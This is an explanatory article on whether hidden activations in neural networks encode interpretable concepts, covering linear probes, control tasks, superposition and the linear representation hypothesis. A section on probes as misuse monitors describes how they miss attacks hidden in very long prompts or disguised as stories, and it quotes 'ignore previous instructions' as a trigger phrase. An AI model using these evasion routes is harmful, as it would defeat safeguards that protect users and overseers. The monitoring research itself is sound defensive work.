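# Whether hidden activations in neural networks encode interpretable concepts

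## What hidden activations are, and what it would mean for them to encode a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. For each input, every layer between the first and the last produces a list of numbers, and researchers call these lists hidden activations. They also call them representations, often without having shown that the numbers represent anything. Engineers don't decide what the numbers should mean. Training adjusts the network's weights, the multipliers that turn one layer's activations into the next, until the outputs are good enough, and the activations are a by-product. Many studies nonetheless report finding nameable concepts in them, such as whether a text is in French, whether a statement is false, or whether a speaker is angry. The significance of these findings depends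 partly on what "encode" means.

### One pass through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Suppose a user types "The capital of France is". Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table, so the five tokens in this example become five vectors. In GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 numbers.

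The vectors then go through a series of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small). Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, adds information from earlier positions. At the position of "is", for example, it can add a weighted mixture of what the model has computed at "capital" and "France". The second, a feed-forward block usually called the MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers (3,072 in GPT-2 small), then applies a function to each number that pushes most negative values close to zero. It then multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 768 numbers. Each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle is the value of one neuron.

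Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Leaving aside some rescaling and a few constants, a layer computes

h ← h + attention(h, vectors at earlier positions)

h ← h + W_out · g(W_in · h)

where g is the function that flattens negative values and the two W's are matrices of weights. The running total h is the residual stream. "Hidden activation" most often means its value at one layer and one position, though neuron values count as well.

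After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

The prediction depends only on the final vector at the position of "is", a word that has nothing to do with France. That vector must therefore differ according to which country the sentence named. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone what form the difference takes, or whether anybody could recognise it as "France".

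### Changing an activation and changing a weight

A toy network with two hidden numbers shows how activations change with the input while weights stay fixed. The network answers a phrase with "oui" if its output score is positive and "yes" if it is negative. The score is 2 times the first hidden number minus the second, so the output weights are (2, −1). The activation is (3, 1) for "Bonjour", (0, 2) for "Good morning" and (−1, 3) for "Thank you".

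| | "Bonjour" | "Good morning" | "Thank you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 5, oui | −2, yes | −5, yes |
| Add (2, 0) to the activation during one run on "Good morning" | 5, oui | 2, oui | −5, yes |
| Change the weights to (2, 1) | 7, oui | 2, oui | 1, oui |

Both edits make the network answer "Good morning" in French. The activation edit lasts for a single run, so the score is −2 again the next time someone types "Good morning". The weight edit lasts until someone undoes it, and it affects each input in proportion to that input's activation, so it also flips "Thank you", which nobody meant to change.

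An activation edit differs from a weight edit partly in how long people leave it in place. If an engineer adds (2, 0) to the activations on every run, every score rises by 4, exactly as if the network had gained one more constant weight.

### Four things "encodes" can mean

Suppose a researcher announces that layer 8 of some model encodes "French". The announcement could mean any of the following:

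- Somebody can recover from the activations, better than by guessing, whether the text is French. The concept is decodable.
- The activations hold the information in a simple format, for instance as one direction in the space of possible vectors.
- The model uses the information: later layers behave differently because of it.
- The label fits. What the model uses really is Frenchness, and not something that usually comes along with it.

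The distinctions between information, format and use follow a scheme in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) for comparing how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. The scheme also includes whether the information is relevant to the system's goals. The question of the label comes from an older dispute in the philosophy of mind.

The decodability of a concept Z from activations h is defined exactly as the information h carries about Z, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). This is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activations minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The philosopher Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a trained classifier gives a lower bound on this quantity. For example, if Z is whether a text is French, and half of the texts are, then H(Z) is 1 bit. If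 the classifier's average cross-entropy on new texts is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about Z.

Decoding a concept from hidden activations is a weak test of whether they encode it, because the input text already contained the information. Success shows only that the layers have not discarded it. The most permissive notion of representation that Baker and colleagues describe counts any quantity that varies with the input as a representation of it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

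A stricter standard for encoding a concept also requires the information to be in an accessible format. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it, and the visual system takes several more stages of processing to make it accessible. Researchers usually count information as accessible if a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. This is a reasonable choice for a transformer, since an MLP begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, but it is still an assumption about how the information is read. Baker and colleagues make the comparison with an encrypted file, whose contents are available only to someone with the key. Even if information is accessible, the network may not use it. A rat's brain might represent the texture of a maze's walls in a form that any decoder could read, while the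 rat finds its way to the food without using that information.

Harding proposes a counterfactual test for use, which reduces the activation's information about the concept, leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model does worse at its task. The first step is difficult because we don't know in advance how the later layers decode the information, so we can't be sure of having removed it in the form they use. The second is difficult because one vector encodes many things at once. For example, in "The man with the children waves at us", an edit meant to remove whether each noun is singular or plural may also damage the model's information about the grammar, and either loss could impair its choice between "wave" and "waves".

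Changing the information in an activation gives more specific evidence than deleting it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, gave a network the phrase "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edited its activation so that "clever" moved from the subject to the object. The network then behaved as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Almost any damage will make a network's output worse, so an output that changes as expected if the label is correct is much better evidence than one that merely gets worse.

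Philosophers have worked longest on the problem of choosing the label. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a puzzle from Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever its owner sees a dog, but also when its owner sees a horse in bad light. The state could mean "dog", in which case the response to the horse was a mistake, or it could mean "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case there was no mistake. Correlation cannot settle the question, because the state correlates perfectly well with the longer description. The same problem arises for a direction labelled "French". It might instead track accented letters, Romance languages, or text about France, all of which nearly coincide with French in an ordinary collection of documents. Distinguishing between these labels requires inputs on which they differ, such as French without accents or an English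 guide to Paris.

### Whether an activation can be wrong

Many philosophers conclude from this puzzle that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. Harding makes this one of three criteria for representation, along with carrying the information and being useful to the system in its task. In her invented example, BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This suggestion makes sense only if some activation could represent "verb" when the word is a noun, and could cause later layers to treat the word as a verb.

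Information alone cannot account for such errors. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for a cup on the right. The person's brain states carry exactly as much information about the cup as they would without the glasses, so the error is not due to a loss of information.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that an activation also needs a history that gives it a function. Neurons early in the visual cortex, for example, have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it, so a neuron that fires without an edge is malfunctioning. Learning can confer functions in the same way, so activations in trained networks could have them too. But it is unclear which function training confers. Harding notes that a language model typically goes through several stages of training with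 different objectives, and that people then study it on tasks for which it was not optimised.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, does not require that a state be able to misrepresent in order to count as a representation. The paper gives four conditions that together suffice: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances vary, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Accuracy by itself explains neither success nor failure. A map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else serves a driver who keeps to the highways as well as a perfect map would, and a driver who holds a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. That seems right, but the disagreement is smaller than it first appears, since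 the example itself needs a map that gets most of Toronto wrong. Yetman rejects the possibility of error only as a test for whether something is a representation. The notion of error is still needed to say, for instance, that a "French" direction misfired on a page of Italian.

How much this matters in practice depends on the concept. Whether a text is French depends only on the text, but whether a statement is false usually depends on the world, and a model trained only on text has had no direct contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models nonetheless have states that are about the world, particularly models that developers have tuned on human judgements of their answers. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, replies that such a model is connected to the world only through the human raters. A researcher can find a direction that separates true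 statements from false ones without settling that argument, but calling it a representation of truth, rather than of what people tend to affirm, takes a side in it.

### From distributed representations to word arithmetic

The idea that a concept might be a pattern across many units, rather than a single dedicated unit, is much older than the transformer. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted it with the "local" scheme of one unit per entity. In a distributed scheme, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. They argued that one advantage of this scheme is that the network generalises automatically when it learns something new. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, through changes to the weights leading out of the chimpanzee pattern, it will also tend to represent gorillas as liking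 onions, because the gorilla pattern shares many of the same units. They observed that people call this transfer interference when it is unwelcome. The "Thank you" column in the toy network is a small example of interference.

In those demonstrations the experimenters often chose the patterns by hand. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) had the network learn its own. He trained it on facts about two family trees, each consisting of a person, a relationship and another person. A single active unit represented each person in the input, so the input made no two people more alike than any other two. Training used back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the output (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*). The learned patterns made explicit some features that were only implicit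 in the facts. Hinton suggested describing a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, rather than declaring that it means "old", to avoid awkward questions about whether the network understands what "old" means.

Word vectors made the idea famous. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig took the vectors that a language model had learned for individual words and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen". In a made-up example with two dimensions, royalty and maleness, "king" could be (3, 1), "man" (0, 1) and "woman" (0, −1). The result is then (3, −1), a royal who is not male. The real model learned its vectors without anyone labelling words as royal or male. The real arithmetic is also less exact than people often assume, because the usual scoring rule excludes the three words in the question from being the answer, and without that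 rule the nearest word is often "king" again. Still, the result suggested that a difference in meaning could be a consistent direction. McCoy and colleagues count these analogies among the findings unified by the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts are directions whose contributions add up.

Those vectors differ from the hidden activations of a transformer in two ways. First, each word had the same vector in every sentence, so the vectors were strictly speaking weights, like the embedding table at the start of a transformer. A hidden activation for "bank" differs between a sentence about a river and one about a loan. Second, adding vectors ignores word order. McCoy and colleagues point out that the word vectors for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. A model that distinguishes the two sentences must therefore do more than add up word vectors.

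In a footnote to the chimpanzee example, Hinton and colleagues remarked that a network can add new knowledge by changing either the weights that lead out of a pattern or the pattern itself, and that working out a new pattern is generally much harder. They meant lasting, learned changes, not edits to a single run. Nearly four decades later, *ReFT* (2024) introduced a method for adapting language models by training edits to their activations while the weights stay frozen. The method was motivated by the more optimistic idea that, because activations carry rich meaning, they may be a better place than the weights to change what a model does. But being able to decode a concept from activations isn't enough to control the model through it, since editing a concept that the later layers ignore would not change the output.

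## Classifiers trained to read concepts from activations

Researchers usually test whether activations encode a concept by training a separate, much smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from them. The network under study stays frozen. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers that take readings at many points inside the network without affecting it.

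### How to fit a linear probe

To fit a linear probe for "French" to GPT-2 small, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 1,000 French texts and 1,000 texts in other languages, ideally on the same topics and of similar length, and label each one.
2. Run every text through the model and store the residual stream at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. This gives 2,000 vectors of 768 numbers each.
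3. Set 400 of the vectors aside. On the other 1,600, fit p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is a list of 768 weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any score into a probability. Fitting means adjusting w and b until p is as close as possible to 1 for the French texts and 0 for the others.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the 400 vectors it has never seen.

The last step is essential because activations have so many dimensions. With 769 or fewer training texts, some choice of w and b would almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the researcher had assigned the labels at random.

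A simpler method, difference-in-means, needs no fitting. The researcher subtracts the average activation of the other texts from the average activation of the French texts, uses the result as w, and places the boundary halfway between the two averages. In two dimensions, if the averages are (4, 2) for French and (2, 2) for the rest, then w is (2, 0) and the boundary is where the first number equals 3, so a new text with activation (3.5, 0) is classified as French. A fitted probe might also use the second number, even though its average is the same for both groups. If long texts raise both numbers equally, subtracting the second from the first cancels the effect of length. Fitted probes therefore tend to be more accurate, but their w shows less directly how French texts differ from the rest.

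### Image categories, board games and maps

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the 1,000 categories it was trained to recognise. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks and fell after almost every block, reaching 31% after the last. The pixels already contained all the information, so the improvement came entirely from the network converting it into a form the probes could use more easily.

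Training directly pushes the last layer to make those categories easy to separate, so it is not very surprising that probes find them in nearby layers. Finding information that the network was not trained to output is more surprising. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from games of Othello. The network learned to predict legal moves without ever receiving a board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. The network seemed to keep track of the board, but in a format that a weighted sum could not recover.

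Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in 2023 that linear probes had struggled because of how the discs were labelled. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes got more than 99% of squares right at the best layers. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. No weighted sum of m and t can reproduce their product, so a linear probe for "black" fails even when it can read both values from the activations. A probe with a hidden layer succeeds because it can compute the product. A linear probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researcher tested for the wrong concept.

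In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether language models represent space and time. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Llama 2 models and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of its name. In the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variance in location for places around the world, 86% for places in the United States and 36% for places in New York City. Similar probes recovered dates, such as when a historical figure died. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than the linear ones.

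But a regression like this could succeed even if the model had no internal map. If the activations encoded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from the training labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries or states out of the probe's training data. The predictions got considerably worse, though they still tended to be in roughly the right direction relative to other places. The activations therefore encode some geography, but less than the headline figures suggest.

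### Hierarchies and moral concepts

More recent studies have examined how the directions for related concepts are organised. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies such as the chain from Osaka to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia. They covered four models and five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Unlike an ordinary probe, their method approximates the model's own computation, using a linear map from the activation for "Osaka" to the activation for "Japan". They inverted the map to get a direction for "part of Japan". For a new item, the predicted parent is the one whose direction has the largest inner product with the item's activation. They tested the maps on branches of each hierarchy that were not used to derive them. For example, they tested maps derived from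 Europe, the Americas and Oceania on Asia and Africa.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent for 93% of organisations, 89% of people, 68% of places and 52% of research topics. An ordinary linear classifier scored between 36% and 72% in the five domains, even though its training data included part of the test set. Directions made by averaging the activations of each parent's members did even worse. Some of the method's errors were odd, such as placing cetaceans among the fish after correctly placing dolphins among the cetaceans. The percentages cover only items whose parent the model could already identify in a multiple-choice question, so they measure how accessible the model's knowledge is, not how much it has.

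The maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues restricted them to between 150 and 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have several thousand. A hierarchy thus takes up many directions, but only a small part of the space. That part also depends on the domain. The researchers used the directions to edit activations, for instance by subtracting "part of France" and adding "part of Germany" while the model completed "Paris is part of". These edits changed the model's answer much less often when the map came from a different domain, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked, even though a map fitted to one domain could often still classify items from another.

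Sakata and colleagues also report that the concept directions form a similar overall shape in every domain, and that this shape differs from the one formed by words from ordinary text. The comparison with ordinary text is less convincing because the hierarchical points had passed through the fitted maps, while the ordinary words were raw activations. The difference in shape may therefore come partly from the processing.

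Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, applied probes to a more abstract subject, morality. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, a probe learned to separate 32 sentences that involve it from 32 matched neutral sentences, using activations from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer. But the test sets had at most 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

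The cosine of the angle between two probes' directions is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, while those for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, had an average of 0.013. The moral directions therefore overlap, but not enough to be a single "morality" direction. The overlap may reflect emotion rather than morality, since moral sentences are usually more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves this question open. The theory also groups care, fairness and liberty against loyalty, authority and sanctity. The angles showed no sign of this grouping, but the statistical test could not have reached significance with any data, because there are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three.

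The size of the overlap also depends on methodological choices unrelated to the model. When the same pool of neutral sentences was the contrast for all six non-moral concepts, the average cosine similarity between their directions rose from 0.013 to 0.53, twice the figure for moral concepts. Switching from fitted probes to difference-in-means raised the moral figure from about 0.22 to 0.41. A probe's direction describes a contrast between two sets of texts, so changing either set may change the direction for what is nominally the same concept.

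### When the probe does the work

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed. The first Othello result raised this concern because its probe had a hidden layer and might have reconstructed part of the board by itself. Restricting probes to weighted sums reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because even a linear probe can memorise words. For example, the activation at "table" almost certainly identifies the word, so a part-of-speech probe can learn that this word is a noun, and do the same for thousands of other words, even if the activations contain nothing that nouns have in common. Words are also a strong clue to many other concepts. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, counting words detects concepts almost as well as probes do.

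In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label and kept it for every occurrence. "Table" might always count as a verb, for example, and "eat" always as a noun. The network can't have worked out these labels, because they don't follow any rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word got which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, show why it matters:

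| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer predicted parts of speech from ELMo's activations with almost equal accuracy, 97.2% and 97.3%. The linear probe's result is better evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because that probe reached only 71.2% when it had to memorise arbitrary labels for words. The probe with a hidden layer could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its accuracy is weak evidence.

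Selectivity has become a standard correction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of raw accuracy to measure decodability. Selectivity works best for concepts that belong to individual words, but whether a request is malicious depends on the whole text. A probe for malice may learn to react to "hack" and "ignore previous instructions" because those phrases predict malice in its training data. A control task won't expose this, because it tests only whether the probe can memorise random labels, but new kinds of data might.

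### Probes as monitors

New kinds of data are a practical problem for AI developers, who now use probes to catch misuse of deployed models. Probes are attractive because they reuse activations that the model has already computed, while a separate language model that reads every conversation can require nearly as much compute as the model it monitors. Probes can also act early. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that lets a probe abort a response before the model produces its next token.

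Anthropic's system for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction uses a linear probe to screen every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. In over 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it, no attacker found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. These results are good evidence for the system as a whole, but they don't measure the probe's contribution separately.

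In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that a probe can fail badly when the input gets longer. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks embedded in very long prompts. Averaging explains much of this, because a malicious request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only about one nine-thousandth of the average. A redesigned probe, which scores short windows of text and takes the highest score, missed only 3% of the long attacks without any training on long prompts. But it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when prompted to check the same requests. Sending Gemini the 8% of cases where the probe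 was least certain gave a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Probes can also detect harmful text better than language models. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which AI agents carried out tasks. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93% of harmful passages, against 73% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. The probe is nonlinear and keeps a running memory of the conversation. A probe without that memory caught 83%, so some of the success comes from the probe's own computation. This matters when probes are used to study what activations encode, though not when they are used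 to stop attacks.

At a stricter threshold, the classifier detected 92% of harmful sessions that an automated attacker had staged but only 73% of those from real deployments, even though its training data included both kinds.

The hardest test for classifiers that detect malicious prompts in general is to evaluate them on a dataset left entirely out of training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers lost 8 to 16 points of AUC under this test. AUC is the probability that a random malicious input gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The paper also cites probes that scored above 98% on familiar data after learning little more than trigger words and typical phrasings. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* gives an example of the same weakness, in which the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency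 exit" set off a probe for high-stakes conversations.

David and Fomin placed an instruction to classify the input just before the point where the probe reads the activations, which improved detection on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points. By this measure, an instruction to sort inputs into "malicious" and "benign" worked no better than one that used the unexplained labels "A" and "B". They therefore don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

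### Decoding without control

A direction that reveals a cyberattack is enough for monitoring, whether or not the model uses that direction. Changing the model's behaviour requires more, because a direction can be good for predicting a behaviour but useless for controlling it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) shows this with probes that predict, before a language model begins its answer, whether the answer will be made up. The probes gave useful warnings, but using them to steer the activations did not correct the answers in any of the seven models. This doesn't prove that the models ignore the information, since steering can fail for other reasons, such as a badly chosen strength.

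At 19 points in the training of two small language models, Wang and colleagues measured how well probes could decode 12 linguistic concepts and how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along the probes' directions. Decodability usually rose and then stayed high. For several concepts, including part of speech, sensitivity peaked early and then declined, though it remained above the level for random labels. A concept can therefore stay just as easy to decode while small changes to it come to affect the model's predictions less.

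A successful probe shows that a concept can be decoded from a network's activations, and if the probe is linear, that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to decode it. Showing that the model uses the concept requires a different kind of experiment, such as Harding's test of removing the concept from the activations.

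## How concepts could be stored as directions, and how many would fit

If networks store concepts as directions, that would explain why weighted sums recover so many of them. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Zhang and McCoy (2026) give in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, a network has a vector for every concept, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts in the input:

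h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Many researchers also give each concept a strength, so that h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ. The direction aᵢ for concept i is the same for every input, and the strength zᵢ is how strongly the input expresses that concept. For most concepts on most inputs, the strength is zero.

Suppose a model with two-dimensional activations represents "dogs" as the vector (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" as (0.6, 1.8). Its activation for "dogs jump" is the sum, (2.6, 1.5). A later layer could detect "dogs" by taking the dot product of the activation with the "dogs" vector, which gives 2.6 × 2.0 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 4.75. For "dogs" alone, the result would be 4.09. The extra 0.66 is interference from "jump". It equals the dot product of the two concept vectors, so it would be zero if they were perpendicular.

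A different reading vector also removes the interference from "jump". The vector (0.476, −0.159) is perpendicular to "jump", and its dot product with the activation is 1 if "dogs" is present and 0 if not. The vector that reads a concept therefore needn't be the one that stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of concept vectors, and linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers each concept's strength. The paper constructs cases in which all the storing vectors point in nearly the same direction and linear reading still works. The angle between two probes, which are reading vectors, is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores the two concepts, unless both kinds of vector are kept close to length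 1, which forces each concept's storing and reading vectors to nearly coincide.

### Reading a concept and steering with it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how the two vectors are related in the last layer of a language model. There, the probability of word y after text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If γ(woman) − γ(man) and the differences for similar pairs all point in the same direction, that is the reading direction for gender.

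Adding the steering direction to the activation makes female words more likely without changing anything else, such as the odds of French against English. A made-up vocabulary of four words shows why this direction can differ from the reading direction. Let "king" be (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). The reading direction for gender is then (1, 0), and the one for French is (1, 1).

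| Added to the activation | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Adding the reading direction for gender raises the scores of the female words, but it also favours French. Adding (1, −1) changes only the gender, because (1, −1) is perpendicular to the reading direction for French. To change only one concept, a steering direction has to be perpendicular to the reading direction of every other concept that can vary freely.

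To get from one direction to the other, Park and colleagues define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which concepts that can vary freely are perpendicular. They assume that a random word's value for one such concept reveals little about its value for another. For example, knowing that a word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They then estimate the inner product from the inverse of the word vectors' covariance matrix, which gives

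steering direction = Cov(γ)⁻¹ × reading direction

For the four-word vocabulary, this formula turns (1, 0) into (4, −4), which is four times the table's (1, −1). Ordinary angles are unsuitable because training doesn't determine them. Doubling the first number in every word vector and halving the first number in every activation would change the angles but not any of the model's predictions.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, using pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words shared a direction far more than differences between random words did. In another test, the model had to complete "Long live the". Adding enough of the steering direction for gender moved "queen" to the top of its predictions and "king" out of the top five.

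They also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product. This is less impressive because the same kind of rescaling has made even random vectors nearly perpendicular, according to work cited by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A similar problem affects a later extension to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. represent categories as polytopes, which are solid shapes with flat sides, and test the idea on more than 900 concepts. But according to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the same geometry appears almost everywhere, including in cases where it shouldn't.

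### Superposition and the number of concepts

GPT-2 small's hidden activations have 768 dimensions, so they have room for only 768 perpendicular directions, and the model presumably needs more concepts than that. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that networks use superposition, storing more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that interfere slightly. This works only if few concepts are active at once, since every active concept adds some interference. Some researchers argue that others have misdiagnosed superposition in real networks.

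Suppose there are m possible concepts, at most k of them are active on any input, and each has a strength between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to recover each concept's strength, to within some error ε, from a weighted sum of the activations.

The proof uses random directions. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With enough dimensions, the cosine of the angle between every pair is below ε/k, and since at most k concepts are active, the total interference stays below ε.

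They also proved that no arrangement can do much better. The proof uses a table with m rows and m columns that lists how strongly each concept's reading vector responds to each concept's storing vector. Ideally, the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But the vectors have only d dimensions, so the table has rank at most d. A low-rank table with ones on the diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. If d is too small, at least one reading vector responds noticeably to 2k other concepts. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so they add up to too large an error when an input contains the corresponding k concepts.

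Classical compressed sensing needs fewer dimensions because its reading method is not linear. It searches all the combinations of strengths that could have produced the activation and picks the one with the smallest total. For k = 10 and m = one million, with natural logarithms and all constants omitted, the formulas give:

| Reading method | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 115 |
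| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 1,382 |

These values show how the required number of dimensions grows, but they are not actual dimension counts, because the constants can be large. If the permitted error is 0.5, the random construction is guaranteed to work only above about 22,000 dimensions, while Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. But the guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up instead of partly cancelling. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, ten active concepts would typically disturb a reading by only about 0.05, and the largest error among a million readings would usually be around 0.25.

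If the number of concepts active at once (k) is fixed, doubling the number of dimensions roughly squares the number of concepts that fit. Doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. A network therefore needs far fewer extra dimensions to store more concepts than to use more of them at the same time. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function, which real neurons have, doesn't substantially improve on plain linear reading.

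### Why training might produce directions

One explanation for why a network would store concepts this way starts from the last layer, where the model has to produce log-probabilities from weighted sums. Probabilities of independent things multiply, so their logarithms add. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, developed this into a theorem. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense, topic and sentiment, generate both a text x and its next word. If a model learns to predict the next word optimally, its final activation is approximately

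f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁|x), log p(z₂|x), …] + b

where p(zᵢ|x) stands for the probabilities of concept i's possible values given the text. Each column of the matrix A is the direction for one value of one concept. If a text is 99% likely to be French and 1% likely to be English, for example, the sum contains −0.01 times the direction for French and −4.6 times the direction for English.

The theorem has three conditions. The word vectors must vary in enough ways to span the space, which is easy to satisfy. The text must also leave almost no doubt about its concepts, which seems unrealistic for short or ambiguous texts. Finally, the probabilities of the concepts given the next word must differ little from one word to another. Liu and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that a typical word is related to only a few concepts, but a word like "bonjour" is almost enough to identify the language.

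Even if all three conditions hold, the theorem doesn't determine the individual concepts. Different sets of concepts can combine into the same activation, especially if there are more concepts than dimensions. Liu and colleagues choose among these sets by also assuming that few concepts are active at once.

A second argument comes from identifiability theory, which studies when data are enough to determine the hidden variables that produced them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to networks trained for classification. Let g be the process that turns variables z, such as "elephant" and "pink", into an image, and let f be the network that turns the image into activations. Both are complicated, but f(g(z)) is a linear function of z if the combined map is invertible, the task depends on all the variables, and training finds the best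 possible solution.

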